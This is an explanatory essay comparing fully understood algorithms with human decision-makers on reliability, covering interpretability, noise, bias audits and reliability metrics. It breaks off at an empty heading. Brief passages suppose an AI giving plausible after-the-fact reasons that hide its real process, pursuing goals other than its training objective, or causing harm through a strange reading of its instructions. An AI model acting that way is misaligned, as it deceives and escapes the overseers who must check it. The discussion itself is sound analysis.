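# Would a fully understood algorithm be more reliable than human judgement? Evidence and limits

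## What is being claimed, and what "understood" and "reliable" mean

Computer programs now make, or help to make, many decisions that people used to make alone, such as who gets a loan, who gets bail and which patient needs treatment first. Some follow rules that somebody wrote by hand. Others are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a program to data (training it). The most capable learned systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, of which there may be billions. Most large networks are opaque systems, meaning that people can observe what they do but cannot yet say why a given input leads to a given output.

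Some people hope that this will change. They claim that a learned system whose workings people completely understood would be more reliable than a human decision-maker, such as a doctor, judge or loan officer. Part of the claim's appeal comes from the thought that nobody can inspect a judge's reasoning either, though writers disagree about how much people and algorithms differ in that respect.

Few authors defend the whole claim, but parts of it are common. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, summarises an engineer's version of the claim, that outside tests give some confidence that a system will behave as intended and that a system people can inspect allows further checks. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues made the legal argument that, with suitable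 requirements in place, using algorithms makes it easier to examine a whole decision process and find out whether anyone has discriminated. Coglianese and Lai argued in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) that digital algorithms need not be perfect, and that a public agency should ask whether they work better than its current human procedures.

### Four claims in one

"More reliable" covers at least four different things, and people often borrow the evidence for one of them to support another. A fully understood system, the thought goes, would

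- (a) treat like cases alike,
- (b) fail in ways that people could foresee,
- (c) be repairable once somebody found a fault, and
- (d) stay the same over time.

A program with fixed weights and exact arithmetic gives the same output for the same input whether or not anybody understands it. Real systems can fall short even of this, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) mentions tiny variations in how computers round numbers as one known cause. But like cases are not always identical. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes image classifiers that went wrong on pictures with changes too slight for a person to see. Such a classifier can be consistent on each picture and still give different answers to two pictures that any person would call the same. Robustness means keeping up performance under changes that should not matter. Understanding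 might well help with this, because someone who knew what the network responds to could work out which changes would alter its answer.

The case for foresight starts from the limits of testing. Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, argued in *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020) that developers cannot simulate every situation a powerful system will encounter, because the world is complicated and other people will change their behaviour in response to the system. His examples include RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knew when he wrote. A system trained in 2020 could not have encountered those factors in training or testing, but it might encounter them years later and could in principle act differently when it did. Somebody able to read the system's workings might still have found the step that checks for them.

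Inspection also has limits. Its most rigorous form is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets the specification of what it should do. MIRI quotes the computer scientist John Fox as saying that this guarantee is only as good as the specification writer's ability to anticipate the conditions and hazards of actual use.

Engineers can already repair an opaque network to some extent by retraining it on better data. But they don't know where the fault was or what else the retraining changed, so they have to test the network again. If they had a full account of how it works, they could change the faulty part and predict the effect.

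Staying the same over time can refer to a program or to its performance. A program that is never changed can still perform worse if the cases it is used on drift away from the cases it was built on, which is called distribution shift. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, and gives interpretability as a reason. Yet, as Lipton points out, borrowers can improve their debt ratio just by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before. If enough of them do this, the same formula will predict repayment less well.

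### Grades of understanding

Lipton warns that "interpretable" covers several different ideas, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the word. The differences matter for the four claims because some grades of understanding support only one or two of them.

A short scoring rule is easy to understand fully. Doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score by rating five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, at 0, 1 or 2 each and adding up the points. In Evan Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman credited the score with removing nearly all the variation among physicians. Anyone can work out the total by hand and see what would have changed it. Lipton calls this level of understanding simulatability, meaning that a person can step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Simulatability depends more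 on a model's size than on its type. A formula with thousands of terms, or a very deep decision tree (a branching series of questions), can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

The obvious reading of a readable part may also be wrong. In a linear formula for flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. If the weight is positive, a reader could wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

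People often understand how a neural network is trained but not the network that training produces. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can learn to follow, can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of weights, and its makers cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, even though they have access to every weight. Lillicrap and Kording attributed this to limits on how far what the network has learned can be compressed into simple rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. However many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter, so a network that plays well has to store much of the game's complexity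 in its weights.

A more elegant learning program would not obviously escape the problem. Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) argues that a short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would rewrite itself as it learned until it looked like noise. A commenter on the essay gave the example that tyres are usually black. No realistic programmer would write that into the source code, so the system would have to learn it, along with countless similar facts, and the result would be about as messy as the world.

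Lipton argues that deep learning is even less well understood than Lillicrap and Kording suggest. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on new data. Deep networks have no such guarantee, so someone can read every line of the training code and still not know whether it will work on a new problem. This matters for stability whenever an organisation retrains its system on new data.

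Explaining a single decision is different from understanding the whole algorithm. A bank can tell an applicant that it rejected the application because of a high debt ratio, and software can highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis. These explanations are useful to the person affected, but they are local, meaning that each applies only to the case it explains. Lipton notes that moving one pixel can produce a very different highlight map. Someone cannot infer from the explanation of today's scan what the system will do with tomorrow's.

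The claim about fully understood systems needs an explanation of the whole trained network on every input. Daniel Filan's *Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) describes tools that would produce such an explanation by turning a trained network into pseudocode, an outline of a program that developers could read without running the network. The pseudocode could use a block such as "detect cats" if that block broke down into smaller and smaller blocks, until someone could work through the smallest ones with pen and paper in under an hour. Filan also requires that the blocks, put back together, give the original network or one so close that the difference is irrelevant, and that they make sense to a human. Describing a 256-layer network as "the first 128 layers, followed by the other 128" would meet the first requirement but not the second, because it doesn't explain what the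 layers do.

A mechanistic explanation is an account of a network's behaviour derived from its weights and structure, without using samples of its outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, contrasts this bottom-up, causal approach with methods that probe a network from outside. A system is fully understood if people know its inner workings well enough to explain and predict its behaviour on any input in a stated range, without running it on each one.

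In the comments on Filan's 2020 essay, a reader classified some familiar examples by this standard, and Filan broadly agreed. The reader counted quicksort, a standard method for putting a list in order, as mechanistically transparent, because anyone who understands the steps knows what it will do with any list. The reader put small decision trees in the same class but called large ones merely interpretable, because one can trace how a large tree reached a particular answer without understanding its overall behaviour. A person showing their working in an exam was also classed as merely interpretable. Filan had two reservations, that the verdict on trees depends on exactly how large they are and that "interpretable" has very little specific meaning.

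Filan also imagined asking a human chess player and a chess program to justify a move. The human's answer was that they wanted to play more aggressively and hoped an attack would follow. The program's was that it had compared 918,912 moves and countermoves and picked the move with the smallest worst-case loss. Filan thought the human's answer was better for exposing mistakes in chess, and the program's for exposing mistakes in how the player thinks. He also thought the program's answer was less likely to have been made up afterwards and was a better guide to improving the player.

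Even this highest grade of understanding has two complications. The first is who must understand the system. Filan requires this only of its developers, and he considers laptops transparent enough to the companies that make them, though no single engineer may know one down to its last gate. The second, raised by a critic of his essay, is that programmers presumably understand the code they write, yet bugs are common in it. Evidently, someone can know how each piece works without noticing everything the pieces will do together.

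### What "reliable" leaves out

NIST, the American standards agency, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given period and under given conditions. It takes this definition from an international standard.

Reliability is different from accuracy. Suppose two systems each read 95 scans in 100 correctly. One fails only on blurred scans, which staff can pull out and read themselves, while the other can fail on any scan. A hospital could plan around the first system's errors but not the second's. Consistency alone does not make a system reliable either, since a rule that refused every loan applicant would be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues count consistency as one dimension of reliability, alongside robustness, predictability and the severity of failures.

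A system that reliably performs "as required" may still lack good values, depending on what is required of it. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, holds that algorithms eliminate noise and to that extent prevent unequal treatment. He also accepts that they can perpetuate discrimination if it has shaped the data they use or the outcome they have to predict. Such a system may do what its owners required every time and still discriminate. Understanding it would expose the problem without solving it. One reader of Wyeth's essay similarly remarked that understanding an AI often just means knowing how it will kill you.

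### Bias and noise

The argument for replacing people with rules relies heavily on noise, which is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case, between people or within one person over time. Bias is the average error of a set of judgements, in one direction. Both can be large. In one insurance company, according to Nesterak's interview with Kahneman, executives expected underwriters to vary by about 10 per cent on the same case, but the actual figure was closer to 55. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* reports that when the same pathologists rated a biopsy twice, their two ratings correlated at only 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

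Kahneman's interview gives the identity that connects the two:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

It holds because each error is the bias *b* plus a deviation *d*, and the deviations average to zero. The squared error is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². When this is averaged over all the judgements, the middle term is zero, which leaves *b*² plus the average of *d*². That average is the square of the noise (measured as a standard deviation).

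A person with a bias of 1 and noise of 4 has a mean squared error of 1 + 16 = 17. A noiseless rule with a bias of 3 has an error of 9, so it is more accurate than the person despite having three times the bias, but a noiseless rule with a bias of 5 has an error of 25 and is less accurate. Removing noise therefore helps only if bias does not grow too much, and in this example the limit is a bias of √17, or about 4.1.

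Squaring the errors is a choice, and it makes one large error count for more than several small ones, which may not match the harm done. More importantly, the identity has no term for understanding. A rule on an index card and an opaque network with fixed weights can both have zero noise.

### Which evidence reaches which part

Equal treatment is the easiest part to test, because researchers can give the same case to many people, or to one person twice, and measure how much the answers vary without knowing which is right. Experiments that compare human judgement with simple formulas can therefore test equal treatment directly, and can also test accuracy once the true outcomes are known. They provide only weak evidence about complex learned systems, because the formulas they use were simple from the start.

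To test whether understanding a system makes its failures foreseeable, someone has to predict from an account of how it works what it will do on untried inputs, and then check. Researchers can do this with small neural networks they have taken apart, though on tasks far simpler than a diagnosis or a bail decision. They can also test whether understanding makes failures repairable, by altering the part that looks faulty and checking whether the result matches their prediction. Reports of fully specified rules that failed in use can count against both claims. One serious failure that nobody foresaw, in a rule that anyone could read, is enough to refute the idea that readability guarantees foresight, though such reports cannot show how often this happens.

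Stability can be seen only over long use, so court records and field trials are the natural sources of evidence. But in court a judge usually sees the algorithm's score and then makes the decision, so the records show the combined effect of both. Comparisons of opaque systems with people show only how reliable a system can be when nobody understands it. If an opaque system is already more accurate than people and treats cases more equally, the case for understanding rests mostly on foreseeing and repairing errors. Nobody has yet directly compared a complex, fully understood learned system with human experts on the same cases.

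## Whether algorithms can be inspected better than people, and what inspection gains

The claim assumes that people can find out more about an algorithm than about a human decision-maker. Much of the argument for this comes from discrimination law. Suppose a job applicant suspects that a company rejected her because of her sex. If a recruiter made the decision, her lawyer can ask why, but the recruiter may not know or may not be honest. If an algorithm made it, the lawyer can ask which facts about applicants it received, what outcome its builders trained it to predict and which past cases they used. Someone can also rerun the algorithm with only the applicant's sex changed. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in their 2019 article on discrimination that nobody can examine a human mind in these ways.

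The rerun works because a program with fixed weights gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, adds that this holds even for a program that uses random numbers, as long as those numbers count as part of the input. People can therefore repeat a case as often as they like. A recruiter is harder to retest, because they will probably remember a CV they have already seen. Researchers can send matched, invented applications to many employers, but this shows a pattern across employers and can't establish what happened to one applicant.

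In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue that algorithms are easier to inspect than people because anyone who builds one has to specify far more than a human decision-maker usually does, and investigators can then examine those specifications. They also warn that algorithms as organisations now use them can increase the risk of discrimination, and that they will make discrimination easier to detect only if the law and its regulators change in the right ways. If a company keeps no training data and refuses to let anyone run its algorithm, a lawyer investigating discrimination is little better off than one facing a recruiter who refuses to explain a decision.

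Some tests work as well on people as on algorithms. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) proposed a statistical measure of unjustified disparities that applies to both. It flags hiring decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the decision-maker intended and whether or not group membership played an explicit part. An auditor with good records can therefore look for bias in a recruiter's past decisions. With an algorithm, the auditor can also test how it would treat invented applicants.

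None of these tests requires anyone to understand the algorithm. An investigator can change one fact and rerun an opaque network as easily as a short formula. The legal argument therefore gives a reason to prefer some algorithms to people, but little support for the claim that full understanding would make algorithms more reliable.

### Whether people are any less opaque

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. People often make choices by intuition, and when they explain those choices afterwards, they are frequently wrong about their own motives.

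Philosophers cite a study of "choice blindness" by Johansson and others as evidence for this view. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) describes the experiment. Participants looked at pictures of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the picture they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. This is good evidence that people can invent reasons without knowing it, but it doesn't show that they always do. Peters objects that Zerilli and colleagues moved from saying that people are "frequently mistaken" about their reasons to denying that human decisions are ever more transparent than algorithms' decisions.

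Zerilli and colleagues thought that an algorithm's decisions should be explained as people's decisions are, by beliefs and goals, rather than by the system's internal architecture. A judge, for example, might say that she refused bail because she believed the defendant would flee. They borrowed the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called this way of explaining behaviour the "intentional stance". Zerilli later added, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, that such an explanation will often be enough to assess whether a decision is justified, provided that it tracks what the system does.

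This would make full understanding unnecessary for many purposes. But even if a rejected applicant is satisfied with the reason given, the bank may not be able to use it to predict how its system will treat the next 100,000 applicants.

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), tested whether people overestimate their understanding of human decisions. Psychologists already knew that people feel they understand everyday devices until asked to explain in detail how the devices work, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. Bonezzi and colleagues ran three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. Some respondents read about a judge estimating whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews or a radiologist reading scans for osteoarthritis. Others read the same description with an algorithm in place of the human. Everyone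 rated their understanding of the decision process from 1 to 7 and wrote a detailed explanation of it, putting "GAP" wherever they did not know something. Half gave the rating before writing the explanation, and the rest gave it afterwards.

| Decision-maker | Mean rating before explaining | Mean rating after explaining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
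| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

Respondents who had not yet explained anything rated their understanding of the human 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Among those who had explained first, the gap was 0.2 points for the judge, 0.3 for the radiologist and 0.8 for the recruiter.

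Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people project, assuming that a judge decides much as they would. To test this, they told some respondents that ordinary people find it easy to estimate the risk of reoffending, and told others that it is very difficult. Each respondent rated their understanding of how a judge or an algorithm makes this estimate, before and after trying to explain it. Among those told the task was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, they fell by 0.48 and 0.91, a difference that could be due to chance. The hint therefore changed how far ratings fell for the judge but had no clear effect for the algorithm. In a further experiment, ratings fell by 0.36 points among respondents who first described how they differed from a radiologist, and by 1.06 among those who did not.

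Bonezzi and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings measure only how well members of the public feel they understand a decision when they have no information about how the decision-maker works. Another radiologist might understand the radiologist quite well. The experiments weaken one common reason for trusting people over machines, the feeling of knowing how a judge thinks, but they do not measure how opaque judges are or how often judges are wrong. Projection can also reduce trust in people, since someone inclined to favour their own sex may expect a recruiter to do the same and trust the algorithm more.

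Bonezzi and colleagues ended by asking whether society might lose out by demanding more transparency of "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms than of less accurate people. A commentary in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, agreed that a solid track record could make up for a lack of understanding, but called "yet more accurate" an important qualifier. Somebody has to show that algorithms are more accurate than people in hiring, healthcare and punishment, as Kleinberg and others tried to do for bail decisions in 2018.

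### Reasons to ask more of machines

Peters points out that even if people are as opaque as algorithms, they differ from algorithms in that giving a reason often affects their later decisions. A loan officer who says he refused an application because of the applicant's short job history may be wrong about what moved him. But having given that reason, he has committed himself to it, and he will often try to act consistently with it on later applications. Stating the reason therefore makes it a better guide to his later decisions than it was to the one he was explaining.

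Explanation software for opaque systems has no such effect. A well-known program called LIME varies the inputs around one case, records how the outputs change and fits a simple formula to them. For a system that diagnoses patients, it might produce "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". The diagnostic system does not use that formula, so running LIME does not change how it treats the next patient. Peters concludes that human decisions are sometimes more transparent and trustworthy than algorithmic ones, but leaves open that algorithms may do better overall. How much this matters depends on how closely people stick to their stated reasons, which researchers could measure. Sticking to a bad reason makes a loan officer's decisions easier to predict but does not make them fairer.

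Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, takes a different approach. He sets out the argument of Zerilli and colleagues as two premises:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

Hill attacks only the second. He argues that we accept opaque people because what goes on inside them is stable, similar from person to person and reasonably safe. A human official may explain decisions badly, but won't decide to turn the universe into paper clips. Some researchers fear that a powerful AI might do something like that because it had found a strange way to carry out its instructions. If they are right, an AI that offers plausible reasons after the fact is more worrying, since those reasons could hide the process that people need to see.

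Hill makes the same point about discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues had replied to worries about biased machines by noting that people are biased too, and that compulsory software upgrades could serve the same purpose as professional training. Hill thinks this reply works only if machines are biased in the ways people are, because a learned system might discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for.

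Insurance underwriters who differ by 55 per cent on the same case are hardly uniform, but this evidence of noise is compatible with Hill's argument if he means the kinds of mistake people make rather than how much they disagree. His argument is also about AI systems as a class, which change quickly and come from many different data sets. Hill concedes that there might be no relevant difference between AI and people if only one kind of opaque AI existed, it changed as slowly as people do, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable. A hospital could get closer to those conditions by keeping a single system unchanged for years, even without understanding it at all.

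Malfunctions are another reason to hold machines to a higher standard. If a self-driving car brakes on an empty road, it may be fair to say that it "believed" there was an obstacle, but an engineer still needs to know whether a dirty lens or a coding error caused the mistake. Zerilli accepts that some situations call for explanations deeper than beliefs and goals. Unlike machines, people also have a right to keep their thoughts private, so someone can demand more openness from machines without overestimating how transparent people are.

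### Access to a system is not comprehension of it

Developers can read and change every weight in a network they have trained. For this reason, the 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, called AIs "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". It argued that if people could observe and modify everything in a brain, they could calculate which changes to its connections would produce the behaviour they wanted. Because they can't, parents have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told.

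The calculation that developers can do on a network is called gradient descent. A training program measures the network's error *L* on some examples. For each weight *w*, it works out how fast the error would change if that weight rose slightly. Then it changes every weight by a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here *η* sets the step size. The program can do this for billions of weights even though nobody knows what any of them contributes to the network's behaviour.

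Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that people should stop using the terms "white box" and "black box" and agree on two facts. First, developers can view and adjust all the weights of a language model (a network trained to continue text), which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Second, if the model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana". The designers of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left in thin air could usually explain that tendency far sooner, and the programmers of an ordinary program such as the Linux kernel could often explain an odd behaviour in minutes.

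Pope told critics that "white box" meant developers control a system better when they can optimise its weights directly, even if they have no idea how it works inside. The term had almost nothing to do with interpretability. On that reading, the essay suggests that developers can change an opaque system's behaviour more effectively than parents or employers can change a person's, but it offers no evidence about understanding such systems.

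Belrose and Pope also argued that developers can reset a system and repeat an experiment exactly, which psychologists cannot do with people. Byrnes accepted this for language models whose weights stay fixed while people use them. But he objected that a system that kept learning would change with every experiment, and even after reading a newspaper, so earlier results might no longer apply to it.

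Readable source code has similar limits. Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that a short learning algorithm would fill up with contents nobody understands. It draws on a theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg, who proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some complexity must be about that complex itself. A sequence's complexity here is roughly the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program can't predict everything a complicated world might produce, so it has to pick up the missing complexity by learning. Wyeth also doubts that short code would make it easier to tell what a system is aiming at. The code that trains a language model rewards it for predicting the next piece of text, but the trained model may pursue something else.

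Even the finished model can look easier to understand than it is. John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) discusses a diagram of causes in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The diagram is easy to follow only because of its labels, which the mathematics never uses. The same kind of model could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If someone replaced every label with random letters, the model would behave the same, but a reader would have to work out what each part stood for. Researchers face the same task when they ask whether some part of a neural network detects trees.

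Labels can mislead in a simple formula too. A term labelled "income" in a bank's scoring formula might hold whatever applicants typed into a form.

Wentworth's title is stronger than this argument supports. A commenter pointed out that a model with five unlabelled parts is obviously easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but that a model with a trillion parts and one with a quadrillion are probably both uninterpretable. As Lipton argued, size matters more than type, so a logical or probabilistic system large enough to match the best neural networks might be no easier to interpret.

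### How understanding could make a system more reliable

Explaining a system does not change what it does. If a hospital receives a complete and correct account of its diagnostic software, the software will still make the same mistakes. Understanding can improve reliability only if people use it to choose a better system, repair the one they have, prove something about it, or decide when to rely on it.

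Inspection can help people choose between two systems that do equally well on tests for different reasons. Suppose two classifiers both read 95 scans in 100 correctly, but one responds to signs of disease and the other to a mark left by one hospital's scanner. Testing them on more scans from that hospital might never reveal the difference, but an account of how each one works would. Researchers once decided against using a neural network on pneumonia patients because a more readable model, trained on the same data, had learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. But people can sometimes make the right choice without understanding either system. Testing the two classifiers on scans from a second hospital, for example, would probably expose the one that relies on the scanner's mark.

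Engineers can retrain a network without understanding it, so understanding helps with repair mainly by letting them predict the side effects. Repair also requires someone to know what the system should have done, which can't be learned from a description of how it works.

Proof can cover cases that nobody will ever test. Take a credit score that adds up facts about an applicant, each multiplied by a weight:

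score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

If *x*₁ is income and its weight *w*₁ is not negative, then raising income by some amount *d* and changing nothing else alters the score by *w*₁*d*, which is never below zero. The bank therefore knows that no applicant will lose points by earning more. Testing a million applicants would make this likely but could not establish it for everyone. However, the proof does not show whether the score is accurate or fair. One reader of Wyeth's essay argued similarly that a well-understood design for advanced AI can block particular failures, but a safe design has to block all of them.

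Finally, understanding a system can help people decide when to rely on it. Hospital staff who know that the software fails on blurred scans, for example, can read those scans themselves. This requires actual understanding, and a neat explanation of a machine might instead give people the same false confidence that Bonezzi and colleagues' respondents had about judges and recruiters. Shen recommends that developers try to make trust match performance rather than maximize trust.

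Shen also questions whether trust requires understanding in the first place. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients with new pacemakers check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop as the device proves itself. In Shen's account, trusting an AI system means trusting it to fulfil a "contract", which specifies the cases it will face, the tasks it must do and what counts as success. How far someone should trust it is then a conditional probability:

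P(the system fulfils the contract | *B*)

*B* stands for all the available evidence about how the system behaves, including tests on unfamiliar data and mathematical proofs. Shen argues that the ability to run the system at will is necessary and sufficient for judging this probability, and that the ability to interpret the system is neither.

The argument works well when people can collect many cases like those the system will handle. Suppose a hospital tests its software on 1,000 new scans drawn at random from its own patients, and the software reads 950 correctly. The standard error of that 95 per cent is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate for such patients is very probably between 93.6 and 96.4 per cent. The hospital can work this out without knowing how the software reads a scan. If it did know, it still couldn't predict from that alone how many scans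 would be blurred.

Testing works less well when nobody can collect the cases in advance, as in Filan's example of the prime factors of RSA-2048. Shen accepts that people must then infer what a system will do from indirect evidence, and that interpretability can help because it may require less data and can work when nobody has fully specified the contract. But an explanation may be wrong, so people must also decide whether to trust it, and a transparent model may perform worse than an opaque one, which would make it less trustworthy.

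Shen's conclusion applies most clearly to the partial explanations available for today's large networks. People who fully understood a system could predict its behaviour without running it, and could look for dangerous inputs directly instead of hoping to find them in testing.

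## What a fair comparison would have to measure

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether diagnostic software that its engineers fully understand is more reliable than its radiologists. Counting each side's mistakes on the same scans would show which is more accurate. A fair comparison would also have to measure whether each gives the same answer when shown the same scan twice, whether a slightly darker image changes that answer, and how much harm the mistakes do.

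Stephan Rabanser and five colleagues at Princeton studied how aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries judge reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reduces their findings to four dimensions and twelve metrics. They meant the metrics for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, for example by searching the web or changing a customer's booking. Most of the metrics would work equally well for a loan formula or a radiologist.

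| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the system behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change in ways that should not matter? | Technical faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
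| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, researchers give the system each task several times. If it succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, it scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task. The overall score is the average over all *T* tasks:

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p* − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the answer from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

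A system that solves a task 9 times in 10 gets a consistency score of (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 on it. A system that solves it 5 times in 10 scores 0, and one that never solves it scores (0 − 1)² = 1, the same as one that always does. Because a system that always fails gets a perfect score, the score is only useful alongside the system's accuracy.

Success rate and consistency together let people distinguish errors they can plan around, like those on blurred scans, from errors that could occur on any task. Suppose two systems both succeed on 60 per cent of attempts. If one always succeeds on the same 60 tasks in 100 and always fails on the other 40, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 60 per cent chance of success on every task, its consistency is only (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04.

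Using few attempts inflates the score. With *K* attempts per task, the expected score is (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, so a coin-flipper scores 0.2 on average with five attempts and 0.5 with two. A radiologist is harder to retest than a program, so with fewer attempts she would look steadier than she is. Researchers would have to give both the same number of attempts or correct for the difference.

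Two other common measures are pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k*, the probability that all of them do (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*). For a system that succeeds 9 times in 10, five independent attempts give a pass@5 of 0.99999 and a pass^5 of 0.59. Which measure matters more depends on what users can do about a failure. A programmer who can check each result and try again may care mostly about pass@5. That measure is less relevant to a patient, who normally gets one diagnosis and can't tell whether it is correct.

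Repeating the same cases also cannot make up for having too few of them. Milletarì and Kundu show that if researchers run *M* cases *N* times each, the variance of the average success rate is

(*τ*² + *w*/*N*) / *M*

Here *τ*² is the variance in difficulty between cases, and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the variance between runs of the same case. Suppose there are 100 cases, and the system gets half of them right 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time. Then *τ*² is 0.04 and *w* is 0.17. Running each case once gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Running each case five times reduces it to 2.7, but more runs can never reduce it below 2. If the hospital's 100 scans are easier than its usual ones, more runs will only make the estimate more precise for easier scans.

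### Changes that repetition alone would cause

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing a system's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before the change, and they cap the result at 1. If rewording the instructions lowers accuracy from 80 to 72 per cent, robustness to rewording is 0.9.

This ratio can miss changes that matter to the people concerned. Suppose a bank rewords 100 loan applications, and the rewording turns ten right decisions wrong and ten wrong decisions right. Accuracy stays the same and the ratio is 1, yet 20 applicants get a different decision. A study of equal treatment therefore has to count changed decisions as well.

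Some of those answers might have changed anyway, because the decision-maker is noisy. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) studied ordinary language models and typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Each model had to say which of two responses to a question was better. To allow for noise in the answers, the researchers sent every original prompt twice. They also sent versions with a change that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the responses or adding an invented citation.

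They then calculated two rates. The consistency rate, CR, is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is merely repeated. The robustness rate, RR, is the share that stay the same after the change. The difference is the excess:

*E* = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

Suppose model A keeps 90 per cent of its verdicts when the input is repeated and 86 per cent when it is reworded, while model B keeps 100 per cent and 90 per cent. Rewording changes more of B's verdicts, because the excess over repetition is 10 points for B and only 4 for A. Yet B has the higher raw robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts kept after rewording. In the experiment, the median typed decision model beat the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests by the raw rate, but in only three by the excess.

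Excess can understate an effect, because a random change sometimes reverses a change that the wording caused. It also doesn't show whether the noise is tolerable. One typed decision model, Solar Decide, had the fewest detectable biases, but it changed about one verdict in ten when Lukassen and colleagues repeated prompts drawn from ordinary user questions. This noise left seven of its twelve tests inconclusive.

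The same subtraction would work for people. Suppose a loan officer changes 15 per cent of her decisions when she sees the same files again, and 18 per cent when the files also list the applicant's details in a different order. The order then accounts for about 3 points, and noise for the other 15. Without the test on unchanged files, a critic might blame all 18 points on the order.

Lukassen and colleagues' results also show that a model can be consistent without being robust. Six of the eight typed decision models repeated more than 99.7 per cent of their verdicts on the same kind of prompt. Yet rewriting the better response in an emotional tone reduced the accuracy of a typical model from 99 to 42 per cent. Some of that fall may be reasonable, because the rewriting may also have made the responses less clear. All eight models were also swayed by which response came first, but this bias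 is easy to remove without understanding it, by asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities.

### Confidence and harm

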